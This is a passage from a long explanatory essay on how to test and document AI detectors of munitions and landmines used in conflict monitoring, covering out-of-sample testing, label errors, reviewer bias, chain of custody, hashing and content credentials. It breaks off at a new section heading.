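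Developers usually divide one collection of images into parts for training, tuning and a final test. The test images are new to the model, but the same people took them with the same cameras in the same places, and they often show the same object. If the images are video frames, a random division can put one frame in the training part and a nearly identical one in the test part. The model can then score well by relying on features of the collection that will be absent where the model is used. An out-of-sample test avoids this by using data collected independently of the data used to build and tune the model.

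A model can be much less accurate on data from outside its training set. A landmine detector by Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) was 99.3 percent accurate on a partly withheld test set but 71.5 percent accurate on a completely withheld one. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, 81 percent of which lost accuracy on outside data.

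### A detector for one submunition

The 9N235 and the 9N210 are nearly identical cluster submunitions that often fail to explode, and they appear widely in footage from Ukraine. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes how VFRAME built a detector for them. Only a few hundred photographs were available online, many of them duplicates, which was too few to both train and test a network. So the team went to a military bomb disposal center in Europe, put a submunition without its explosives on a turntable, and took about 200 photographs. Software used these to build a 3D model accurate to less than a millimeter.

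The team used the model to render more than 10,000 training images, varying the light, dirt, damage and camera lens. Because software placed the munition in each scene, it could label the images automatically. The team then 3D-printed replicas and photographed them outdoors. Harvey and LeBrun explain that a detector trained on rendered images gives misleadingly good results when all the test images are rendered too, because the two sets share artificial textures.

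The test set contained 2,099 labeled instances of the munition. The detector found 2,076 of them, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms, which gives

recall = 2,076 / (2,076 + 23) = 98.9%

precision = 2,076 / (2,076 + 63) = 97.1%

These figures apply at a threshold of 0.641. They don't give a false positive rate, which would require the number of images or objects that the detector correctly left unflagged. The precision also won't hold in an archive where almost no videos contain the target object.

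A more specific weakness is that only 44 of the test set's 2,099 instances, or 2 percent, were in pictures from social media, which is where an investigator would use the detector. Of the rest, 727 were in pictures of real munitions with the explosives removed, 606 were in pictures of replicas, and 722 were in pictures that mixed the two. The overall recall of 98.9 percent reflects 23 misses, which Harvey and LeBrun do not break down by source. Recall on the social media pictures could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent (21 out of 44), if all the misses were there, to 100 percent, if none were. Even 44 hits out of 44 would show only that recall on such pictures is probably above 93 percent, assuming that the instances are independent.

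The score also depends on what the team counted as a munition. A 9N235 that has lost its nose and fins is just a metal tube, and the developers chose not to detect it because tubes would cause too many false alarms in an archive search. They note that a mine-clearance team would probably want to find such a tube. Developers should therefore state which objects they chose to exclude from detection.

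Harvey and LeBrun warn that their numbers depend entirely on a test set that is "not transparently disclosed", and that without recognized benchmarks developers can too easily claim high success rates. They reasonably chose not to publish the test set because realistic fake images could feed disinformation and field photographs could reveal sensitive locations. They propose that an oversight committee certify benchmark datasets. Such a committee could keep the images secret and run each detector itself, which would also prevent anyone from training on the test.

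### Searching the Syrian Archive

VFRAME had already tried an earlier detector on a real archive. In a 2022 pilot, the detector found more than 1,000 videos showing the RBK-250 cluster bomb in the Syrian Archive, according to *VFRAME*, an award notice from the Austrian arts institute Ars Electronica. The archive, which Mnemonic maintains, held over 3 million videos, or about 10 billion frames. Meedan, a nonprofit that supported the work, similarly reports that the pilot processed about 3.5 million videos and found around 1,000 showing the bomb.

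This is good evidence that the software is useful for finding leads. No team could watch 3 million videos, and a thousand relevant ones are valuable even if the software missed many others. But neither organization reports how many flags the reviewers rejected or how many videos showing the bomb the software missed. At this scale, even a detector that wrongly flags one frame in a million would produce 10,000 false flags.

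Measuring recall in such an archive is hard because so few of the unflagged videos show the bomb. If the detector missed as many RBK-250 videos as it found, about one unflagged video in 3,000 would show the bomb, so reviewers who watched a random sample of 3,000 would expect to find only one. Reviewers would have less work if they started with videos that investigators had already found by other means, such as witness reports or captions, and counted how many the detector flags. If it flagged 150 out of 200, its recall on them would be 75 percent. Its recall on the whole archive would probably be lower, because a video that people can find through its caption is likely to show the bomb clearly.

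The innovation foundation Nesta describes a related experiment, which tests whether a detector trained on synthetic images helps investigators find British-made cluster munitions in airstrike footage more efficiently than filtering by hand. The interim results in its account are encouraging, but final conclusions were still to come. In 2023, the team behind the 9N235 detector said it planned to develop a version for drones, detectors for other munitions and a mobile app. Some of the most informative testing since then has come from research on mine clearance.

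### Butterfly mines in a nature preserve

The PFM-1, or butterfly mine, is a plastic mine about 12 centimeters wide that aircraft and rockets scatter over large areas. Metal detectors rarely find it. The Binghamton University paper *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin, *Geomatics*, 2026) tested whether a neural network could find the mine in ordinary drone photographs.

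Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air* describes how the team used several drones and smartphones in different seasons to take more than 5,800 pictures of an inert PFM-1 mine on gravel, short grass, bare soil, leaf litter and light snow. They trained one model on these pictures alone and another on the same pictures plus COCO, a public collection of labeled pictures of everyday objects, to help it distinguish the mine from clutter. For the out-of-sample test, they photographed the inert mine and painted 3D-printed replicas in new places with different cameras. The plastic for each replica cost about a dollar, and the team had checked the replicas against a scan of the mine.

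The *Geomatics* paper gives a precision of 78 to 91 percent and a recall of 76 to 88 percent against validation data for several versions of the model. Out of sample, precision was 74 to 80 percent and recall 14 to 24 percent. Rock-Torcivia breaks down the results for the two main models, using the team's internal test as the comparison:

| Training images | Precision, internal test | Recall, internal test | Precision, out of sample | Recall, out of sample |
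|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
| PFM-1 and COCO | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

The first model went from missing 7 mines in 100 to missing 76. Its precision rose, but this doesn't mean it performed better on the new pictures, because it flagged far fewer of the mines and the proportion of pictures with mines may have differed between the tests. Red Sky Alliance writes that the COCO model did modestly better on the unseen images, which is true of its precision but not of its recall.

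Place, camera and object all changed together, so the study can't show which of them caused the drop. The object is a plausible cause. The inert mine has a Cyrillic letter cut into one wing to mark it as a training device, and a network may learn to rely on that letter, which live mines don't have. A detector might also find plastic replicas more easily than real mines. Rock-Torcivia reports that replicas scored between 75 and 80 percent on precision, recall and average precision, while inert mines scored between 60 and 70 percent. The team suggests that imperfect paint or the carved letter might explain the gap. These scores must come from different images or settings than those in the table, since a detector that finds at least 60 percent of both kinds cannot have an overall recall of 24 percent.

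Training on replicas can work well in other conditions. Kunichik's *Landmine Detection with a Mobile Application* reports 89 percent recall on images of real mines for a phone app trained on replicas. Mines are presumably easier to detect in a close-up phone picture than in a drone picture taken from 10 or 20 meters up, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they are a reason to distrust any single figure for "landmine detection".

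How useful a recall of 14 to 24 percent is depends on the task. Karwandyar told Binghamton University (2026) that the method is a first pass to determine whether an area is potentially hazardous. If a field contains 20 mines and the detector finds each one independently with a probability of 14 percent, it has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) of finding at least one. At 24 percent, the chance is above 99 percent. The detector could therefore help to identify a minefield even though it would miss 15 to 17 of the 20 mines on average. But the assumption of independence is generous, because if all the mines lie in the same tall grass, the detector may well miss all of them for the same reason. An empty result is thus poor evidence that a field is safe.

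Even this test was easier than use in a war zone would be. The team worked on a university campus, without rubble or dense undergrowth, and one of the test objects was the same inert mine used in training.

### When the reference labels are wrong

A test compares a monitor's output with labels drawn by people, and those labels can also be wrong. The SULAND dataset contains 33,771 images of imitation PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines, most taken in Italy, with a separate set from the United States for out-of-sample testing. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked the dataset frame by frame and found mines without labels, labels that continued after the mine had left the picture, boxes in the wrong place and boxes around marker flags. In the American images, the codes for the two mine types were swapped.

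They relabeled the whole dataset and then graded the original labels as though a detector had produced them. On the Italian images, the original labels had 62.1 percent precision and 51.1 percent recall. The low recall overstates how many mines the first labelers overlooked, because a badly misplaced box counts as both a false alarm and a miss. But more than a thousand training images with no mine marked in the original labels did contain one.

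Errors of this size can be larger than the differences between detectors. Lekhak and colleagues trained five sizes of one detector on the new labels and scored the same detections against both the new and old labels. On the Italian test images, the average score was 87.5 percent with the new labels and 43.0 percent with the old ones. (The score is average precision, with a detection counted as correct if its box and the labeled box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together.) On the American images, correcting only the swapped codes raised the average for detectors trained on the old labels from 10.1 to 35.0 percent. Most of the apparent drop in performance on another continent was therefore due to a clerical error.

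Bad labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 munitions and the labelers overlooked the 100 that lie in deep shade. If the monitor misses the same 100 and finds the rest, its measured recall is 900 out of 900, or 100 percent, although its true recall is 90 percent. This is more dangerous than making a monitor look worse, and it seems likely wherever people label a test set from the same images that the monitor will search, because an object hidden from the camera is hidden from both the labelers and the monitor. Tests of satellite monitors against damage that UN analysts marked by eye could have the same problem.

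A seeded field avoids this problem because researchers place the objects themselves and know where each one is. *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* (2023) describes one as a long-term benchmark for moving detection methods from the laboratory to the field. The Demining Research Community runs and has published data from such a site in Pawnee, Oklahoma, which contains 150 explosive remnants at varied depths. Inserting clips of known content into a video archive would serve the same purpose.

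Where people have to label by eye, at least two should do it separately, and the developer should publish how often they disagreed. If two experts disagree about one building in ten, the developer should explain any claim that the software is 98 percent accurate at classifying the same set of buildings.

### Places and people that the test leaves out

Correcting the labels narrowed the gap between Italy and the United States, but the same five detectors still averaged 87.5 percent on the Italian test images and 42.9 percent on the American ones. Lekhak and colleagues then tested 35 detector configurations, and every one scored lower on the American images. The losses varied enough to change the ranking. A small model from the YOLO family was best in Italy, at 90.8 percent, but most of that family stayed below about 53 percent in the United States. The best detector there was RF-DETR-Large,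 a slower model that fell only from 88.0 to 79.9 percent, though it still missed about a third of the American mines. A buyer who compared only the Italian scores would have chosen the wrong detector for use in the United States.

An average over many places can hide this kind of failure, so developers should report error rates separately for each region, season, type of camera and type of object relevant to the use. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall in one group is above 90 percent, a developer needs at least 29 independent examples with no misses, because a monitor with 90 percent recall would detect all 29 just under 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). Some test sets will have fewer than 29 examples from a poor rural district, and the developer should then say that the monitor's performance there is unknown.

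Conflict footage varies in quantity and quality for reasons that have little to do with the violence. According to an Ars Electronica archive entry on VFRAME, most objects of interest appear in only a few videos, often from low-resolution cameras. Harvey and LeBrun found that footage from Ukraine was measurably sharper than footage from the earlier conflicts they had analyzed. A detector that performs well on Ukrainian video could therefore do worse on video from an older war or a war in a poorer country.

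People also have to film an attack before a monitor can find it. Suppose two districts each suffer 100 cluster attacks. In one, residents film half of them on good phones, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the videos. In the other, few people have phones or dare to use them, so they film a tenth of the attacks, and the monitor flags 60 percent of the blurrier clips. The monitor reports 45 attacks in the first district and 6 in the second. Correcting for the monitor's recall would give 50 and 10, which is still badly wrong, because tests of the software don't measure how many attacks went unfilmed.

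The choice of what to detect creates a similar imbalance between the warring parties. A detector for 9N235 bomblets won't find the other types in the American cluster shells that Ukraine has fired since 2023. An archive searched only with that detector would be a poor basis for comparing the two armies' use of cluster weapons, even if every finding were correct.

One partial remedy is to map where a monitor is likely to miss things. *AI Supports Specialists in Battlefields by Detecting Landmines and Other Unexploded Ordnance* describes a heat map, developed by the company Safe Pro Group, of the estimated probability that the company's model can detect explosives at each location. Open grass gets a higher estimate than a thicket. If the estimates have also been tested, users can tell whether a location with no detections is one where the model was unlikely to detect explosives anyway.

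### Testing again after an update

Monitors change often. Nesta describes a munitions search in which researchers tag relevant video frames and the system feeds the tags back into training. Retraining probably improves the detector, but the published error rates then apply only to an earlier version. It also leaves fewer videos for independent testing, since any video used in training has to be excluded.

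An update can improve a monitor's performance on familiar material and worsen it elsewhere. In the SULAND results, when Lekhak and colleagues retrained the smallest of their five detectors on the corrected labels, its score rose from 60.1 to 84.7 percent on the Italian test images but fell from 36.6 to 30.7 percent on the American ones. All scores were measured against the corrected labels. The other four detectors improved on both sets of images. A developer who tested only on the Italian images, or looked only at the average of the five detectors, would have missed the decline.

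A new version of a monitor needs a new out-of-sample test before anyone relies on its findings. It also needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.641 from one version may not mean the same as 0.641 from the next. Two versions with equal recall can still disagree about a particular video, so investigators need a record of which version produced each finding. Changes outside the software can also make an old test obsolete, such as a new camera, a platform that compresses video more heavily, or the first snow.

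### The reviewer is part of the system

Most plans for automated monitoring rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but reviewers also make mistakes, some of them in response to the machine's output. The reliability of a reviewed finding therefore depends on the combined error rate of the software and the reviewer. Suppose a monitor produces 100 flags, of which 40 are real. A careful reviewer might confirm 38 of the real ones and 6 of the 60 false alarms, so 86 percent of the confirmed findings would be correct. A reviewer who trusts the machine might confirm all 40 real ones and 54 of the false alarms, so only 43 percent would be correct, yet both sets of findings could be labeled "verified by a human analyst".

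Psychologists call such deference automation bias and have studied it for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments.

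Experts also defer to AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

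The order in which software lists its results also affects how people judge them. Dror and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners ranked lists of candidates from a database search, after secretly moving the true match up or down. The match's position affected how often the examiners missed it, and their false identifications were more likely to involve candidates near the top of the list. Munition detectors often present their flags as ranked lists too.

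Reviewers are more likely to miss real cases when those cases are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for a target among other objects missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer with a long queue of mostly false alarms is in a similar position, and may start rejecting real cases out of habit.

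None of these experiments used war footage, and a submunition with six black fins is easier to recognize than an early tumor, so the effect could be much smaller in an archive team. But an organization that tells a court its analysts catch the software's errors can easily test whether they do by adding known false alarms to their queue.

### Blind review and recorded disagreement

In a blind review, reviewers give their own answer before they learn what the software concluded. The queue has to include unflagged clips, some of which the team already knows contain munitions, because a queue of only flagged clips reveals the software's conclusion even if the score is hidden. This takes more time, but unlike ordinary checking, it lets the team estimate what the software missed and get a human judgment that the software did not influence. A reviewer who has already seen a box around an object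 labeled "9N235, 94%" offers much weaker support, because a wrong label may lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

The relabeling of SULAND shows how a careful check can fall short of this. Three reviewers independently examined each proposed correction, and the majority decided. But they looked at sheets of 50 cropped images grouped by type of correction, so they knew what change the relabelers had proposed. The sheets also contained only changed boxes, so the reviewers could not find a mine that both sets of labels had missed.

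Teams should keep the reviewers' first answers as well as the final one. Votes of three to zero and two to one produce the same majority label, but a defendant would want to know which it was. Records of disagreement can also reveal that a review is only a formality. If out-of-sample tests suggest that about 60 percent of a monitor's flags are real in similar material, but reviewers have confirmed 995 of the last 1,000, either the material has changed or the reviewers are not really checking.

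Reviewers can also overrule the software too often. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. To find out whether reviewers are too trusting or too suspicious, a team has to settle a sample of the disagreements with evidence that neither the reviewer nor the software had, such as a site visit or a video from another angle.

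## Provenance and chain of custody for machine findings

A reviewer can confirm that a frame shows a submunition, but not where the video came from or what the software did to the frame beforehand. Those facts have to come from records made at the time. A machine finding therefore needs documentation of both how the source item got from the event to the archive and how processing turned it into a finding.

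A failure in the history of either the video or its analysis can ruin the finding. Suppose a video has an 80 percent chance of being genuine and unaltered, and the software has a 95 percent chance of having read it correctly. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 76 percent. Software that was right 99 percent of the time would raise that chance only to about 79 percent.

### One video, from upload to archive

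Suppose a resident of a shelled town films an unexploded submunition on 12 March and posts the video on social media the next day. The platform compresses the video and deletes the time and location that the phone stored in the file. An archive that finds the post on 16 March can download only this altered copy, so it should try to get the original from the resident. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* reports that in *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, the European Court of Human Rights criticized reliance on an incomplete copy of a video when the authorities had not obtained the original.

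The archive should save what is online without waiting for the original. Graphic footage can be strong evidence of a crime, but platforms are especially likely to remove it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a standard guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, advises investigators to save the most reliable version they know of if removal seems likely, and to look for a better one afterwards.

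Investigators need to save more than the video file. OHCHR asks them to record the web address, the page's source code and a full-page screen capture showing the date and time. It treats these three as a minimum standard for evidence in court. Best practice is to add the media file itself, metadata such as the uploader's ID and the upload time, relevant comments, and a hash. Investigators should also use a computer with a synchronized clock and record who collected the item, from which IP address and under what virtual identity.

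The minimum standard is too low for a machine finding because it leaves out the media file, which is what a detector analyzes. With only a screen capture, nobody could rerun the detector or show which video it had processed.

The archive now knows when the video was uploaded and when it was collected, but it has only the resident's word for when it was filmed. The archive also can't be sure that the resident was the first to share the video. OHCHR recommends the phrase "first copy found online" because an earlier copy may have disappeared or circulated in a private chat.

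After collection, the archive should keep one copy unaltered and run the detector on a separate working copy. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in another location, and to check the hashes of random samples regularly for file decay. The chain-of-custody log should also record each copy made.

A monitor that scans a live stream and saves only what it flags discards the material needed to estimate how much it missed. But OHCHR warns against collecting more than an investigation needs, partly to protect people's privacy. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a random sample of the unflagged material and restrict access to it.

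### What hashes and timestamps prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a number, called a hash, with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Since 2004, however, researchers have been able to make pairs of different files that share a hash under the older MD5 function, which is why OHCHR tells investigators to follow the currently accepted standard.

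A match with the hash from 16 March shows that the file is unchanged, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. If the resident posts the same video on two platforms, each will compress it differently, so the two downloads will have different hashes even though nobody has tampered with either.

The hash also has to be somewhere that the archive's staff can't change it. An administrator who controls both the file and the list of hashes could replace the file and enter a new hash. One safeguard is to chain the entries in the log:

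hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and each entry's hash depends on the one before it. If someone alters entry 40, the hashes of entry 40 and every later entry will no longer match. But as *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the registry is still a single system that an administrator can tamper with. The administrator could recompute the chain from entry 40 onwards. To prevent this, the archive has to regularly give its latest hash to someone outside the archive.

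A trusted timestamp shows that a video existed by a certain date and has not changed since. The archive keeps the video and sends only its hash to a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the current time and returns a receipt. Anyone can later check the receipt offline against the authority's certificate.

Public ledgers are an alternative that doesn't depend on one company. OpenTimestamps hashes the hashes of many files together in pairs, then does the same with the results until one value is left. It writes that value to the Bitcoin ledger, so a single transaction can timestamp any number of documents (*snaproot*, 2026). For an archive of 3 million videos, like the one VFRAME searched, proving that a particular video was included would take only about 22 other hashes. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of AI-written software, used both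 kinds of timestamp. When the researchers checked, 71 of their 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached the Bitcoin ledger.

A timestamp shows only the latest date a file could have been created. If the archive gets a timestamp for a video at 09:40 on 16 March, the file existed by then, but it could be a reposted ten-year-old video of an earlier war. To show that a video is recent, investigators need something in it that didn't exist before a known date, such as a crater that is missing from a satellite image taken on 11 March.

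A hash also cannot show that the file was genuine when the archive collected it. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, notes that an entirely AI-generated video can have a coherent history of upload and preservation. If someone posts a fake on 13 March and the archive collects it on 16 March, every later check will correctly confirm that the file has not changed since 16 March.

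Archivists use "authenticity" to mean that an item has not changed since collection, or that someone has documented every change. OHCHR adopts this meaning in its chapter on preservation and notes that the legal meaning is different. An archivist who testifies that a video is authentic may therefore be vouching only for how it was kept after collection, while the judge takes the testimony as a statement about the event.

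### Two guides without legal force

The Berkeley Protocol covers how investigators should work. The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) use past judgments of international criminal courts to advise parties on what they should be able to show about a video, photograph, satellite image or intercepted call, including where it came from, when it was made and who has held it since.

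Neither guide binds a court, so following them doesn't by itself make a monitor's finding admissible, and a judge can accept an item whose collector didn't follow them. Dashti describes their importance as practical, since they supply a shared vocabulary and indicate what a reasonable party can provide.

Both are also getting old. The Leiden researchers used case material only up to December 2021, before realistic AI-generated video was widely available, and they say in their disclaimer that they don't claim the guidelines represent current best practice. OHCHR released an advance version of the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 and a final version in 2022 that still appears to be the latest. A revision may follow. In *Call for Feedback*, an undated survey run in cooperation with OHCHR, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust ask investigators where the protocol falls short and where those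 who use AI most need guidance.

The protocol contains the beginnings of a standard for machine findings. When investigators monitor websites with automated tools, OHCHR says they should always record each tool's name and version and the information they entered into it. These records are enough to describe a keyword search, but a neural network's result depends on much more.

### A record that lets an outsider repeat the result

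The table gives an invented record for one finding by a munition detector with a threshold of 0.641, the value Harvey and LeBrun used for their detector.

| What to record | Example | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | SHA-256 hash of the archived video | To confirm that the software processed this copy |
| Preprocessing | One frame per second, resized to 1,280 pixels wide | To obtain the same frames |
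| Model and version | Hash of the model file; versions of the supporting software | To run the same detector, since a version name can cover several files |
| Settings | Minimum object size, random seed, any written prompt | To repeat choices that can change the score |
| Threshold | 0.641, set before the search | To check that nobody lowered it to catch this video |
| Raw score | 0.66, frame 23, with the position of the box | To see that the video passed only narrowly |
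| Reviewer | First answer, whether the score was visible, final answer | To judge how independent the human check was |
| Changes | Cropped and brightened for publication | To get back from the published picture to the original |

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. A 40-second video at 30 frames per second has 1,200 frames, but software that samples one frame per second examines only 40. A submunition visible for half a second may not appear in any of them. If an outsider repeats the analysis but starts sampling a few frames later, the detector may miss a submunition it found the first time, and the two sides could argue about the model when the sampling caused the difference.

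Dashti gives a similar list of what matters for software that detects AI-generated media. It includes the exact input, preprocessing, model version and threshold, error rates on comparable material, and the effects of compression and resizing. These matter just as much for software that detects munitions.

The records also have to be linked to each other. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a proposal for preserving records of exchanges between AI agents, stores both the records and the relationships between them, and its verifier checks whether the records are intact separately from what they mean. A monitor's finding should contain the hash of its source item, and the archive should then hash and timestamp the finding. Otherwise the archive could hold an intact video and an intact score sheet with no proof that they belong together.

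Teams should also test the verification software. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* reports that two of its own checks compared a constant with itself and so could never fail. A simple test is to alter a file deliberately and see whether verification fails.

The processing record matters more for some types of monitor than for others. If a detector flags a clear picture of a submunition, an expert can examine the picture without relying on the software. Nobody can see from a radar echo that a house has collapsed, so a finding from one of the Ukrainian damage maps depends entirely on its processing. The source history of the radar data is much simpler than that of the picture, because anyone can download the same Sentinel-1 images from the public archive.

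An opposing expert who can repeat a result can look for mistakes in it, for instance by changing the image's brightness slightly and seeing whether the score drops sharply. Repeating the result doesn't show that it is correct, because a detector that mistakes a drainpipe for a munition will probably do so every time.

### Withdrawn models, varying results and enhanced images

Many teams may prefer to send images to a commercial AI model over the internet instead of running their own. The company can withdraw that model years before a trial. The team will still have the input, the prompt and the answer, but nobody will be able to run the model again, so an opposing expert can't test it on similar images. Running the original images through a newer model only produces a new finding. If the two models learned from much of the same data, their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

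Once a model has been withdrawn, its old output is best treated as a lead that explains why someone looked at the video. A qualified person who identifies the munition from the original frame can provide the evidence instead. The withdrawal does much more damage when no person can verify the finding by eye. Teams that expect to go to court should use models whose files they can keep, or have an independent laboratory test a hosted model while it is still available. They should also regularly run the same control images through the model, since a company may update it without changing its name.

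Some systems give different results from one run to the next. Language models that describe images often choose at random among likely words. Even an ordinary detector can produce slightly different scores on different chips, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Scores of 0.6412 on one machine and 0.6408 on another would fall on opposite sides of the 0.641 threshold.

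When results differ slightly between runs, the team should publish the score as well as the verdict. When they differ more, the team should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If a system wrongly flags an innocent video in 20 percent of runs, an analyst who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one flag, and a record containing only that run would look normal.

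Suppose the system flags a video as showing a munition in seven runs out of ten. The 70 percent figure measures how consistently the system gives that answer, not the probability that the video shows a munition. Even as a measure of consistency it is rough, since with only ten runs the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The seven flags also don't corroborate each other, because the same model could make the same mistake each time.

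AI enhancement causes a different problem because it alters the evidence before the detector processes it. Suppose a dark object occupies 12 by 12 pixels in a frame, and an AI tool enlarges it to 96 by 96. The object now has 9,216 pixels instead of 144, so the tool generated at least 98 percent of them. A tool trained on pictures of munitions may turn a vague smudge into an object with fins. If the detector then identifies the fins, its finding is based partly on the enhancement tool's guess.

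The team should keep the original frame, document any enhancement and run the detector on both versions. If only the enhanced version passes the threshold, the finding depends on the enhancement, and the detector's published error rates don't apply unless its test images were enhanced in the same way. Sometimes no unenhanced original exists. Dashti points out that phones may routinely use AI to improve pictures as they take them, without anyone intending to deceive.

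### Signed content credentials

Cameras and editing programs can record an item's history from the start. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for this, with version 2.4 appearing in April 2026. As C2PA (2025) explains, its "content credentials" bind a signed record to the file. For a photograph, this works as follows:

1. The camera's software computes a hash of the image. This "hard binding" ties the credential to that image, and any later change to the image makes the credential invalid.
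2. The software adds assertions, which are statements about the image. One must list actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can give further details, such as the time and place.
3. It connects the assertions in a structure called a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate identifies whom the key belongs to.
4. If the device is online, a timestamp authority confirms that the image and its credential existed at that moment.
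5. When someone edits the image in compatible software, the program writes a new credential and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient".

To check the credential, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The program can then report the credential as well-formed, valid and trusted.

"Trusted" refers to the signer, which is usually the device or software, not the person holding the camera. An extension, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person add their own signature. That could help a professional investigator, but a resident of an occupied town may have good reason not to sign a video of the occupying army.

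C2PA states that credentials do not establish whether the provenance information is true. Dashti makes the same point about version 2.4: successful validation shows that nobody has altered the assertions, but not that the signer or device was trustworthy or that the event happened as shown. The location may come from a jammed GPS receiver, the camera may have filmed a staged scene, or someone may have stolen the signing key. The threat model in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) includes an attacker who compromises a signing key for less than $50,000. C2PA's certificates do record a security level for the signing product, which gives a checker some idea of how well the product protects its key.

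War makes the system harder to use. Without internet access, a camera can sign a picture but can't obtain a timestamp. C2PA allows someone to add one later, but only while the signing certificate is valid, and without one the credential becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Credentials also get lost easily. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva note that a screen capture or a platform's compression is enough to separate a file from its credential. So even if the resident's phone had signed the video of 12 March, the archive would probably have received it without a credential. Dashti concludes that a missing credential is ordinarily neutral, particularly for older, reposted or conflict-zone material.

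The standard may be more useful for the monitors themselves, because their operators control the equipment. Version 2.3 of C2PA extended credentials to live video, so a fixed camera on a ceasefire line could sign its stream. The format also allows custom assertions, which a monitoring center could use to publish an annotated image with the source image listed as an ingredient and the model version, threshold and score recorded. One signed file would then contain the history of both the image and the finding, though the signature would not show whether the detector was right.

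### Apps that record evidence at the scene

Capture apps address the weakest part of the video's history, the period before the archive finds it. The International Bar Association launched one such app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. When someone films with it, the app records the time and the phone's location, using GPS, nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, and computes a hash. The user then sends the encrypted footage to a secure server, where the organization keeps the original and logs access to it. The footage bypasses social media, so no platform strips its metadata or deletes it. Other apps, including ProofMode and Tella, also attach a time, a location and a hash.

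Footage from the eyeWitness app first featured in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In September 2018, a military court in South Kivu convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity for attacks on villages in 2012. The app did not exist until three years after the attacks, so its pictures could show only the traces that investigators documented later. It could help establish when and where the investigators took each picture, but linking the traces to the attacks and the commanders required other evidence.

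An app also helps only if people installed it before they needed it. Most people who suddenly see an attack will open their phone's normal camera, and someone who expects to pass a checkpoint may not want to carry an app for documenting war crimes. Archives will therefore still consist largely of ordinary videos with incomplete histories.

### Material from people who film under fire

The main objection to strict provenance rules is that a court requiring original files, full metadata and signed credentials would exclude much of what residents and local journalists record, while accepting material from armies and well-funded organizations more easily. A resident who made a recording may have since lost the phone, fled or died. Rules that look neutral would favor whichever party had the better equipment, and an army that destroyed phones would benefit from doing so.

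Dashti proposes requiring more foundation for an item when more depends on it. A background picture from social media needs less support than a recording of a commander ordering a crime, and a video that matches what many witnesses have said needs less than an uncorroborated one. Gaps in the foundation can reduce the item's weight, and a serious enough weakness can still lead a court to exclude it. Courts should also consider what the party offering the item could realistically have preserved.

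This approach seems better, but it has a drawback. A forger can also claim that the platform removed the metadata, so a court that is lenient about gaps will be lenient toward some fakes. Proportionality limits the damage by requiring more proof where a fake would matter most, and the remaining risk is a reason to look for independent corroboration.

The argument for leniency is much weaker when the gap is in the processing record. The resident could not control what the platform did to the video, but the organization running the monitor chose the model and the threshold and could easily have saved both automatically. It also controls the information an accused person would need to challenge the finding. Dashti argues that judges should not dismiss an objection as too vague when the other side holds the relevant source material, and the same should apply to model files and logs. If an organization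 cannot say which version of its software flagged a video, a court can still consider the video but has little reason to give the software's score any weight.

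## Fabricated inputs, false claims of forgery and independent corroboration

An archive can keep perfect records of a video that somebody faked before uploading it. The people with the best reason to fake one are often those being monitored. A party to a conflict can gain by fabricating a violation and blaming the enemy, by hiding its own violation, or by persuading the public that a true finding is false. These incentives grow with the monitor's influence. Few people would bother to plant false evidence in a map that only researchers read, but doing so would be worth considerable effort if the map could trigger sanctions or bring in foreign troops.

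### Four kinds of misleading input

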